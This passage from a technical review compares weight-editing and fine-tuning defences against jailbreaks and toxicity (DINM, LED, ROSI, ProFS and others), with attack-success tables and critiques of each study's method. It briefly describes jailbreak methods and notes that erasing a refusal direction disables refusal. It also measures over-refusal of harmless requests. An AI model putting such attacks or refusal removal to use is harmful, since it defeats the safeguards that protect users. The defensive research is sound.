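| | Summarising | 16.4 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 15.2 |

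The safe-answer figures are averages of two tests, one with a harmful question alone and one with a new question inside a new attack prompt. DINM gave the most safe answers on both models, and on Mistral it kept far more of the knowledge score.

DINM's lead on Llama-2 may be smaller than it looks. In the paper's appendix, the three DINM edits score 84.3, 87.5 and 92.8 per cent, which average 88.2 rather than 92.2. The lowest score only matches DPO's, so the result depends on which example the editor picks.

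A bigger problem is the added sentence $S$, which Wang and colleagues describe as part of DINM, mentioning nothing similar for SFT or DPO. They did test DINM's parts separately on the main test set. The table gives the share of safe answers when both the question and the attack prompt were new.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Added sentence, no training | 55.3% | 74.8% |
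| Training, no added sentence | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Both (DINM) | 77.5% | 93.6% |

On both models, the sentence alone helped more than the training alone. On the two tests used to compare DINM with fine-tuning, leaving out the sentence lowered DINM's score by about 12 points on Llama-2 and 25 on Mistral. DINM led SFT by only about 11 points on Llama-2 and 10 on Mistral, and DPO by 8 and 3. These numbers come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough, but the sentence could account for DINM's whole lead. Rewording the sentence to tell the model more bluntly to refuse unsafe requests raised the edited Llama-2's defence against new attack prompts from 77.3 to 90.9 per cent. A fair comparison would add the same sentence to the fine-tuned models' prompts.

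Mistral's knowledge score probably collapsed under SFT and DPO because of over-refusal. This version of Mistral-7B is a base model, not yet trained to hold a conversation. Both methods trained it only on attack prompts, with refusals as the right answers, so the training data contained no examples of questions it should answer. Its summarising score rose slightly, which suggests that training did not ruin its general ability. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already learned to answer ordinary requests, lost half a point on knowledge questions under SFT and five points under DPO. Wang and colleagues do not report what the fine-tuned Mistral models wrote, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data might have prevented much of the damage.

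DINM used ordinary data in its KL penalty, but removing the penalty lowered Mistral's knowledge score by only 1.5 points on the main test and raised Llama-2's. Limiting training to ten steps on a single matrix probably protected the models more than the penalty did.

Some of DINM's safe answers are poor. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the edited Mistral where to sell stolen art, and the model declines, then repeats a sentence about the law again and again. A later re-test, discussed below, accounts for such repetition.

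### Whether DINM removes toxicity

Wang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the source of harmful output, while fine-tuning only bypasses it. Following Lee and colleagues, they trained a classifier on toxic online comments and measured how closely the columns of the edited matrix pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. On Mistral-7B, DINM reduced this measure of toxicity by 2.72 per cent. SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged but shifted the activations entering the matrix, which DINM did not change at all.

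That last result is weak evidence, because DINM could not have produced any other. DINM freezes all the earlier weights that produce the activations, so the same input always gives the same activations. The 2.72 per cent is stronger evidence, but it is a small change compared with the jump in safe answers. Training may only have made the matrix produce refusals, and a model can refuse more often with its toxic content intact. Undoing only the toxic part of the edit and checking whether attacks succeed again would help to settle the question.

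Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical. They note that their analysis may not cover every case, that it treats a whole layer as one region, and that DINM removes only some of the toxicity.

The researchers also found that an edit based on one kind of harm protected against the other eight. After the edit, Mistral gave safe answers more than 95 per cent of the time and Llama-2 more than 70 per cent. They suggest that different harms draw on the same region of the model, but a general tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern.

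### LED: training early layers to correct late ones

LED takes nearly the opposite approach. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, consider it impractical to erase all the harmful knowledge in a model. They leave the layers that favour harmful answers untouched and train earlier layers to change what those layers receive. The method has three steps:

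1. **Find the safety layers.** Remove a run of consecutive layers, up to half the model, and give the shortened model a plain harmful request. If it now gives a harmful answer, the missing layers are candidates. The layers that turn up most often across many requests become the safety layers. In the four models that Zhao and colleagues examined, most of these were early layers.
2. **Find the target layers.** Run successful jailbreaks through the model and decode the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final one. Then compare the score of the harmful token that the full model chose with the highest score of any token at that layer:

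$$T(h_\ell) = \frac{v_\ell(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(v_\ell)}$$

3. **Train the early layers.** Adjust the safety layers and a few middle layers so that the stream at each target layer decodes to a safe answer.

If a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" a score of 0.4, and the full model goes on to say "Sure", the layer's toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 become targets. The training loss for a target layer $t$ is

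$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log P\big(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t\big)$$

where $X_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful request and $h_t$ is the stream at that layer. On Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues trained layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15, with layers 29 to 31 as targets. On Llama-2-7B they trained layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15, with the same targets. The training set came from 200 plain harmful requests and contained no jailbreaks, although choosing the targets took 500 of them.

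The table compares attack success rates for layer-specific editing (LED) and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trained on the same data. The GPTFuzzer attack mutates human-written jailbreak templates, and DeepInception hides a request inside nested fictional scenes.

| | Mistral-7B, no defence | LoRA | LED | Llama-2-7B, no defence | LoRA | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.8% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
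| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 39.6% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 71.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

LED was much safer than LoRA on Mistral, and it reduced conversation quality only slightly. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.26 to 7.08 on Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 on Llama-2. SafeDecoding, a defence that raises the probability of safety disclaimers as the model writes, lowered the scores more, to 6.89 on Mistral and 5.99 on Llama-2.

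That table of helpfulness scores omits LoRA. Zhao and colleagues plot LoRA's helpfulness on Mistral in a separate figure, alongside its ASRs for different training-set sizes and choices of layers, but they discuss only the ASRs. The paper therefore has stronger evidence for LED's advantage over LoRA in jailbreak resistance than for any advantage in capability. More training data made LoRA considerably safer, though still less safe than LED, so 200 requests may have been too few for a fair test. When the EVA team later used LED as a baseline, LED lowered MT-Bench scores more than it had in these tests.

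### SafeTuning: selecting individual neurons

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, narrow the training further, to individual MLP neurons. Their method, SafeTuning, measures a neuron's contribution to its layer as

$$c_i = a_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. For each request they list the top 3 per cent of neurons in every layer. They keep the neurons that appear on the list for all the harmful requests, then drop those that appear for all the ordinary ones. The subtraction is meant to spare neurons that the model needs for language in general.

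Zhao and colleagues use the model itself to generate the training data. They boost the activity that accompanies refusal in these neurons, which makes the model refuse harmful requests, and collect 300 of the refusals. These match the model's usual wording, which public safety datasets often don't. Training then updates the weights that activate the chosen neurons and the vectors those neurons output.

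The method was tested on 100 harmful requests with four attacks. Random search tries small changes to a prompt and keeps those that help the attack, and AIM is a role-play template. The win rate in the last row comes from 200 ordinary requests.

| | Vicuna-7B, no defence | SafeDecoding | SafeTuning | Llama-2-7B-chat, no defence | SafeDecoding | SafeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 33% | 2% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
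| ASR, PAIR | 66% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR, random search | 95% | 40% | 13% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| ASR, AIM | 68% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 61.5% | 44.3% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 36.2% | 60.0% |

SafeTuning had the best win rate of any defence on both models, though Vicuna still lost about seven points. The other three baselines filter prompts or add instructions and examples to them. None of the four baselines is ordinary fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether SFT or LoRA would have done as well with the same 300 refusals. The study also calculates ASR by checking the first 32 tokens of each answer for listed refusal phrases, which is a lenient test for a model that has just trained on refusals. A second language model scored the answers for harmfulness and gave a similar ranking.

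### Scaling attention heads

An attention block contains several parallel heads. Each head produces a vector, and part of the block's output matrix $W_O$ maps that vector into the residual stream. A defence can strengthen or weaken a head by scaling its vector. If the scaling factors are fixed, a developer can build them into the weights.

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, use fixed multipliers. They designed the method against a simple jailbreak that puts a harmful request into the past tense. They look for heads that are active when the jailbreak works but not when the model refuses, and train a vector of multipliers $s$ for each of them. If $H$ is the head's output, then

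$$(H\odot s)\,W_O = H\,\big(\operatorname{diag}(s)\,W_O\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The right-hand side needs only a new $W_O$, so the scaling is a direct weight edit and adds nothing to the running cost. On Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues compared it with several kinds of fine-tuning. Over-refusal here is the share of refusals on a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

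| | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Scaling only | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| SFT, 5% refusals in the data | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8% |
| SFT, 30% refusals in the data | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| DPO | 38% | 33.2% | 68.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 84.8% | 68.2% |
| Scaling, then fine-tuning | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Scaling alone ranks between the two SFT runs on safety and over-refusal but below both on MMLU. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut MMLU from 72.2 to 50.3 per cent, while the ASR fell only from 38 to 26 per cent. The full ASGuard method fine-tunes the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removes them. This returned MMLU to its original level on both models. The finished model contains no scaling, so the full method is a form of fine-tuning, not a weight edit.

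AttentionSwitch, which Obidov and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses multipliers that vary from one token to the next. For each selected head, the multiplier is

$$\alpha = \exp\left[\lambda\tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is a normalised copy of the head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to, and $d$ is its length. Training sets $w$ and $b$ and, at the same time, selects which 20 per cent of the heads to scale. With $\lambda = \log 5$, the multiplier on a head's output can range from one fifth to five.

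No fixed change to $W_O$ can reproduce this, because $\alpha$ depends on the token. The scaling also applies only while the model processes the prompt. AttentionSwitch is therefore a small added component with around 10,000 trained parameters, not a weight edit.

The earlier table of SFT and LoRA results on five models comes from the same study. The averages over those models with 120 training examples are as follows.

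| | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests accepted | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7% |
| SFT | 98.7% | 25.6% | 83.8% | 32.2% |
| LoRA | 88.0% | 61.1% | 40.8% | 25.9% |
| ASGuard | 85.6% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 57.5% |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.1% | 96.8% | 13.0% | 57.7% |

AttentionSwitch rejected as many attacks as SFT and kept the original model's MMLU score. But the SFT and LoRA baselines were probably badly tuned, as noted earlier, so the MMLU gap is weak evidence of how AttentionSwitch compares with well-run fine-tuning.

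Obidov and colleagues also generated new GCG and PAIR attacks against models they had defended using only 30 examples. Models defended with AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2 per cent of these adaptive attacks on average, compared with 65.7 per cent for ASGuard and 59.2 per cent for the undefended models. The test did not include SFT or LoRA.

With fixed multipliers, again using 30 examples, the average share of attacks rejected was 82.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent when the multipliers varied and 71.2 per cent with no defence. More than half of the improvement therefore came from varying the multipliers, which a weight edit cannot do.

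### How much the choice of location matters

All these methods rest on the idea that some parts of a model matter more for safety than others. To test this for DINM, Wang and colleagues edited other layers of Mistral-7B. The average share of safe answers was 96.6 per cent when they edited layer 32, which DINM chooses, but 77.6 per cent for layer 31, 76.7 per cent for layer 15 and 67.9 per cent for layer 1. With the added sentence but no training, it was 71.6 per cent.

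The large drop between neighbouring layers is suspicious. When any of the other three layers was edited, the model still failed on 19 to 29 per cent of the attacks it had trained on, compared with 5 per cent for layer 32. Ten steps may have been too few to train those layers properly. The last layer acts directly on the output, so a small change there can take effect sooner.

The Llama-2 results are better evidence that the choice of layer affects how well an edit generalises. After an edit to a randomly chosen layer, the model resisted 96.9 per cent of the attacks it had trained on, slightly more than with DINM. But when both the question and the attack prompt were new, only 60.1 per cent of its answers were safe, compared with 77.5 per cent with DINM. Its knowledge score was also lower, at 45.3 compared with 53.4.

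The LED team ran a similar test on Mistral-7B.

| Layers trained | ASR, AutoDAN | ASR, PAIR | ASR, DeepInception | ASR, GPTFuzzer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 17.7% | 12.3% | 39.9% | 13.3% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 24.8% | 19.0% | 43.0% | 15.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.8% | 78.4% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 (LED) | 11.2% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 7.08 |
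| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24.6% | 13.4% | 32.7% | 26.7% | 6.78 |

Training layers 2 to 9 gave the lowest attack success rates on three of the four attacks but the worst conversation score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low score to the model refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training only layer 13, which is not a safety layer, worked nearly as well as training layer 4 and lowered the MT-Bench score less. Finding the safety layers may therefore matter less than choosing a layer early enough to influence the targets.

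The choice of layers does not explain LED's advantage over LoRA. When Zhao and colleagues restricted LoRA to the safety layers, the model became clearly safer only against the GPTFuzzer attack. They suggest that LED works because it trains several late layers to decode to refusals, whereas LoRA trains only the final output.

DINM and LED also differ in which layers work best to train. On Mistral-7B, DINM worked best at the last layer, while LED achieved almost nothing by training layer 26. These results can both be true because the two methods train towards different goals, so the best layer depends partly on the method. A successful edit therefore does not prove that harmful behaviour is stored in the layer it changed.

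The main evidence on neurons comes from removing SafeTuning's subtraction step, which excludes neurons that ordinary requests also use. Zhao, Ke and Huang found that without this step, random search attacks succeeded 26 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and GCG attacks 8 per cent instead of 1. The model also began to break down on harmless questions. When asked whether stainless steel can be magnetic, it filled its answer with repeated fragments of formatting code. These results suggest that it matters which neurons a method avoids, but the answers to harmless questions were selected examples, and the ablations did not test a random set of neurons of the same size.

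Park and colleagues compared the attention heads they had linked to the past-tense jailbreak with random heads. Switching off the linked heads lowered the jailbreak's attack success rate by 4 to 13 points across four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points. The linked heads contribute to the jailbreak, but most of the attacks still worked without them.

In AttentionSwitch, choosing which heads to scale made a modest difference. The model rejected 92.3 per cent of attacks with every head scaled, 94.7 per cent with the heads that ASGuard's procedure picks, and 96.6 per cent when the selection was learned together with the multipliers. Choosing the heads well therefore raised the rejection rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for letting the multipliers vary.

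## Strengthening refusal or removing toxicity along a direction in the weights

DINM, LED and SafeTuning change few weights, but all three use gradient descent to find the new values. Other edits calculate the new values using averages and linear algebra, without training. A model's activations tend to shift in a consistent direction when a request is harmful or a text is abusive, and these edits use a formula to strengthen or remove that direction in the weights that produce it.

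### Finding the refusal direction

To find the direction, a developer runs a set of harmful requests $D_h$ and a set of harmless ones $D_b$ through the model. At one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt, the developer records the residual stream $h(x)$, averages it over each set, and subtracts:

$$s = \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{x\in D_h} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b} h(x)$$

Averaging removes most features specific to a single request, such as its topic, and keeps those the harmful requests share. It also keeps any accidental difference between the two sets, so the sets need to match in style.

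Abu Shairah and colleagues built ROSI (Rank-One Safety Injection) on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in many open chat models. Anyone with access to the weights can disable refusal by erasing this direction, and adding it can make a model refuse harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues choose the layer whose direction produces the most refusals of harmful requests while barely changing the model's predictions on harmless ones (a KL divergence of at most 0.1). They then scale that direction, $s$, to length 1.

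Finding the direction takes very little data. Qwen2.5-3B refused 89.8 per cent of plain harmful requests before editing and 99.1 per cent after an edit based on a single pair of prompts. With 10 to 100 pairs, the refusal rate ranged from 96.6 to 99.5 per cent. The direction also transfers between languages, though unevenly. A direction from English prompts raised Yi-6B's refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 34.6 to 77.8 per cent, while one from Arabic prompts raised them only to 50.9 per cent.

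### What ROSI adds to the weights

ROSI changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\,\bar{w}^{T}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the edited matrix writes

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(\bar w\cdot x)\,s$$

The added vector always lies along $s$, but its size and sign depend on $\bar w\cdot x$. Because $\bar w$ is the average row of $W$, $\bar w\cdot x$ is the average of the entries of $Wx$, the unedited matrix's output. For example, if the entries of $Wx$ are 3, −1, 2 and 0, their average is 1 and the edit adds $\alpha s$, which moves the output towards refusal when $\alpha$ is positive. If the entries are −2, 1, −1 and 0, their average is −0.5 and the edit adds $-0.5\alpha s$, which moves the output half as far in the opposite direction.

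Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input, which receives a component proportional to $s$. The formula does not guarantee this effect for any particular request. A 32-layer model has at least 64 of these matrices, so irregular pushes may partly cancel, but the evidence that the total push favours refusal comes from experiments, not the algebra.

The size of the push also does not depend on whether the request is harmful. *WAQS* (2026) criticises single-direction weight edits in general as static, because they add or remove the same direction whatever the input. If the model still answers harmless requests after ROSI, it is probably because those requests start far enough from refusal that a moderate push does not make the model refuse them.

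### Results on nine models

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested ROSI on nine chat models that already had safety training. In the table, DAN is a set of role-play jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak combines tactics that real users have tried. The last column gives the average change across six benchmarks, which cover exam questions, science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

| Model | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance | Capability, average change |
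|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.3% → 1.0% | 42.3% → 8.2% | 99.4% → 99.0% | −0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.5% → 0.1% | 98.8% → 99.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% → 0% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3% → 0% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 99.2% → 95.9% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% → 7.0% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.7% → 6.7% | 93.7% → 61.5% | 99.6% → 98.6% | −0.6 |
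| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 11.7% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100% → 99.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.3% → 5.0% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 100% → 99.4% | +0.2 |
| Yi-6B | 52.0% → 15.3% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% | +1.4 |

The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell by half, from 58.5 to 29.2 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 54 points, a large improvement for an edit that needs no training, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Models that started with low rates ended with very low ones, while the Qwen and Yi models remained easy to jailbreak.

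Capability hardly changed on average, but the averages include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and scores on it rose for all nine models. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell slightly for eight of the nine, including a 1.3-point drop for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The largest drop on a single benchmark was also for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 67.6 to 63.2. None of the six benchmarks requires long answers or worked mathematics.

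Benign compliance fell most in the two smallest models, by 7.2 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. Everyday instructions are an easy test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on harmless requests that look harmful. Adding a refusal direction to the activations as the model ran increased refusals of these requests by at least 10 points.

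That result may not carry over exactly to ROSI, because steering activations and changing weights are not equivalent. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains the difference for a block that adds $F(x)$ to its input $x$. Changing the block's weights alters only $F(x)$, while steering after the block acts on the whole sum, $x + F(x)$.

Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test their claim that ROSI matches the robustness of fine-tuning with far fewer resources. Their main tests compare each model only with its own unedited version, and no table includes a model fine-tuned to refuse. They present ROSI as an addition to other defences, not a replacement.

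The edit was also less effective on the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 32 billion parameters. It reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak only from 83.3 to 72.6 per cent. The quality of that model's direction is probably not the reason, because the same direction cut the rate to 34.5 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.9 per cent using the smaller model's own direction.

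The number of layers edited mattered more than which layers were chosen. In Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-3B, refusals rose as the edit extended outwards from the layer that supplied the direction, then levelled off once it covered about 30 to 40 per cent of the layers. Editing randomly chosen layers gave a similar trend on average, but results varied widely between random selections.

### Models without refusal, and later fine-tuning

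ROSI needs an existing refusal direction to amplify. The Dolphin models, whose developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety, have a weak one at best. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore extracted the direction with a system prompt instructing the model to reject harmful requests, and removed the prompt after the edit. Dolphin's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then refused 86.0 per cent of plain harmful requests, up from 50.0 per cent. When they extracted the direction without the prompt, the edit lowered refusals to 33.6 per cent.

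Refusing plain requests did not make these models hard to jailbreak. After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin Llama refused every plain harmful request, but DAN attacks still succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time, down from 90.3 per cent.

In an appendix, Abu Shairah and colleagues report combining ROSI with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat for 3,000 steps on a general instruction dataset, using either LoRA or SafeLoRA, a variant that confines the changes in selected layers to directions associated with safety. They applied ROSI before or after the training.

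| Order | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8% |
| LoRA only | 82.7% |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% |
| SafeLoRA only | 95.5% |
| SafeLoRA, then ROSI | 98.9% |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100% |

Applying ROSI before fine-tuning protected the model, but applying it afterward repaired little. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that a rank-one edit cannot easily restore safety that fine-tuning has disrupted. The Dolphin results suggest another possibility, that LoRA had weakened the direction and a safety prompt would have brought out a better one. The experiment tested only one model on plain harmful requests, and did not test jailbreaks or capability.

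The protection may not survive later fine-tuning either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tracked what happened to directions written into the weights when the model was fine-tuned afterwards. On average, training moved the edited weights only 0.4 per cent of the way back to their original strength along the direction, and never more than 2 per cent, yet the behaviour could still revert substantially. An edited model therefore needs to be tested again after fine-tuning, even if the edit is still in the weights.

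### Tying refusal to the model's own judgement of harm

ROSI applies the same push whether or not a request is harmful. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating two directions that comparing harmful and harmless prompts can mix together. The answer direction $v_a$ separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and the benign direction $v_b$ separates safe requests from harmful ones. *LLM-VA* finds both using linear classifiers on the output of each attention or MLP block. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all 12 models examined, which suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

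Their edit makes the first signal follow the second. They want the edited matrix to satisfy

$$v_a\cdot W'x = r\,(v_b\cdot Wx)\quad\text{for every } x$$

where $r$ adjusts for the different scales of the two signals. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

$$W' = W + v_a\left(r\,v_b^{T}W - v_a^{T}W\right)$$

Multiplying on the left by $v_a^T$ cancels the old answer signal and leaves the scaled benign signal. Like ROSI, this is a rank-one change, but here the push depends on the benign signal in that block. Editing one block shifts the inputs of the next, so the method recomputes the directions and repeats the edit up to 30 times.

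In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on 12 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, attack success fell by an average of 18.5 points and over-refusal by 22 points. Most defences reduce one but increase the other. The models kept 95.9 per cent of their scores on six ordinary tasks, but only 91.6 per cent on GSM8K, the mathematics test. The baselines all steer along directions, and none is a model fine-tuned for safety. Each test set held about 50 requests, and the experiment was run once. Results on unfamiliar datasets varied between models.

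The design has an obvious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. If a jailbreak disguises a harmful request well enough for the model to register it as safe, the edit pushes the model towards answering. The paper did not test attacks built to do this.

### ProFS: deleting toxic directions

Weight editing can also remove a harmful direction instead of strengthening refusal. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) and compares it directly with fine-tuning. Its main tests measure toxicity, not jailbreak resistance, in the same way as Lee and colleagues' study of DPO.

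ProFS starts from pairs of toxic and clean sentences on similar subjects. At each layer it edits, it works as follows:

1. **Subtract.** Put the activations for the toxic sentences in the rows of a matrix $X_t$ and those for the clean ones in $X_c$, then take the difference.
2. **Remove the mean.** Let $\mu$ be the average of the clean activations, and delete everything along it:

$$T = (X_t - X_c)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^T}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

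3. **Find the main directions.** Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that account for most of what remains in $T$. Keep the first $k$.
4. **Project.** Remove those directions from the second MLP matrix:

$$W' = (I - P)\,W,\qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^T$$

After the edit, $v_i\cdot W'x$ is exactly zero for every input, so the block can no longer write along the deleted directions. ROSI's shift, by contrast, is reliable only on average. The deletion covers only the MLP blocks in the edited layers, so attention blocks and earlier layers can still write along the same directions.

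Uppaal and colleagues checked what the directions mean by finding the words closest to each. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, the first two corresponded to insults and swear words, and the next two to topics such as politics. They used cross-validation to choose how many directions to delete, settling on two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models. They warn that a poor choice can badly damage a model.

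The mean matters because it carries punctuation and common words. Skipping the second step reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 9.9 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for the full method, but the model also began to produce nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9. Editing layers 15 to 24 reduced toxicity most, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised it from 48.0 to 74.6 per cent.

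### The link between ProFS and DPO

The argument that ProFS resembles DPO begins with a model of the activations. Uppaal and colleagues assume that a toxic sentence and its clean partner share a context and differ in a toxic component:

$$x_t = a_t\mu + Bf + \tilde B\tilde f + u_t,\qquad x_c = a_c\mu + \tilde B\tilde f + u_c$$

The columns of $B$ are toxic directions, those of $\tilde B$ are context directions, $f$ and $\tilde f$ measure how much of each is present, and $u$ is noise. Subtracting the two embeddings removes the context, and projecting out $\mu$ removes the mean. Only toxic signal and noise remain, and SVD finds their strongest directions.

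They then simplify DPO to a single layer in which the probability of the next token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(w_y^T W x)$, where $w_y$ is the token's output vector. With clean text preferred, the first gradient over $N$ pairs is, up to a constant,

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} \;\propto\; -\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_{c,i}\,x_{c,i}^T - w_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}^T\right)$$

Substituting the components of $x_t$ into the gradient gives the term $w_t f^T B^T$, which contains the toxic directions, along with terms for the mean, the context and the noise. DPO needs many examples to average out the noise. ProFS is a denoised version of one DPO step in the sense that it is designed to isolate the toxic directions before changing any weights.

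The derivation has gaps. It drops a normalising term that cancels exactly only when both answers have the same context, but then $x_t$ and $x_c$ are identical, so there is no toxic difference to find. It also places the toxic directions on the input side of $W$, while ProFS removes them from the output side. Real DPO also takes many steps through a nonlinear network.

Uppaal and colleagues measured how much of DPO's first gradient lies within the directions that ProFS deletes. The share was well above that of a random matrix, and it grew in later layers and with more training pairs. This is better evidence than the algebra that the two methods begin by changing the weights in related ways.

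### ProFS against DPO

The comparison on GPT-2 medium varied the number of training pairs and, in one test, the share with swapped labels.

| Training pairs | DPO toxicity | DPO perplexity | ProFS toxicity | ProFS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 29.7 | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 29.7 | 40.7% | 31.2 |
| 50 | 47.4% | 29.8 | 30.6% | 31.4 |
| 500 | 37.6% | 29.8 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 29.8 | 26.6% | 32.3 |
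| 500, half mislabelled | 51.4% | 30.0 | 28.2% | 32.0 |

With little data, ProFS reduced toxicity far more than DPO, though it raised perplexity slightly and DPO did not. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. But DPO does much better with more data. Lee and colleagues had used DPO with all 24,576 pairs from which these samples were drawn, and cut the same model's toxicity score by 54 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for ProFS in this study. The two studies' scores may not be strictly comparable, but ProFS's advantage probably depends on data being scarce.

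Mislabelled data made the DPO model more toxic than the original but hardly affected ProFS. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of one row of $T$, and SVD finds the same directions either way. The drawback is that ProFS deletes whatever distinguishes the two sets, without using the labels to tell which end of a direction is toxic. The sets must therefore differ in toxicity and little else.

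Neither DPO nor ProFS much reduced general capability in models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. Mistral-7B's average, recalculated from its seven task scores, was 64.2 before any change, 64.6 after DPO and 63.2 after ProFS. The other three models' averages stayed within 0.6 points of the original after either method. DPO used LoRA in these tests.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS slightly beyond toxicity. They gave ProFS and DPO 500 examples of broadly helpful and harmless answers, then had a language model compare Mistral-7B's answers before and after each method. The judge preferred the ProFS version to the original 78.2 per cent of the time and the DPO version 74.1 per cent. However, a preferred answer can still be weak. When asked how to build a phishing site, the edited model replied that the user couldn't, then repeated this at growing length while adding that the user would probably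 succeed. A GPT-4 judge preferred that reply to the original model's.

### Weight arithmetic

In weight arithmetic, a developer fine-tunes two copies of a model, or fine-tunes one and leaves the other unchanged, then subtracts one set of weights from the other. The difference is a behaviour vector, a direction in the weights that the developer can add to a model to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it. Fine-tuning is needed to create the vector but not to apply it.

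In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the base model on harmful data and subtract the base model's weights from the copy's. They subtract the largest 10 per cent of these changes from the weights of the model they want to protect. They then steer that model's activations towards safety, so the results of the full method do not show the effect of the weight edit alone. They do not compare their method with a model fine-tuned for safety.

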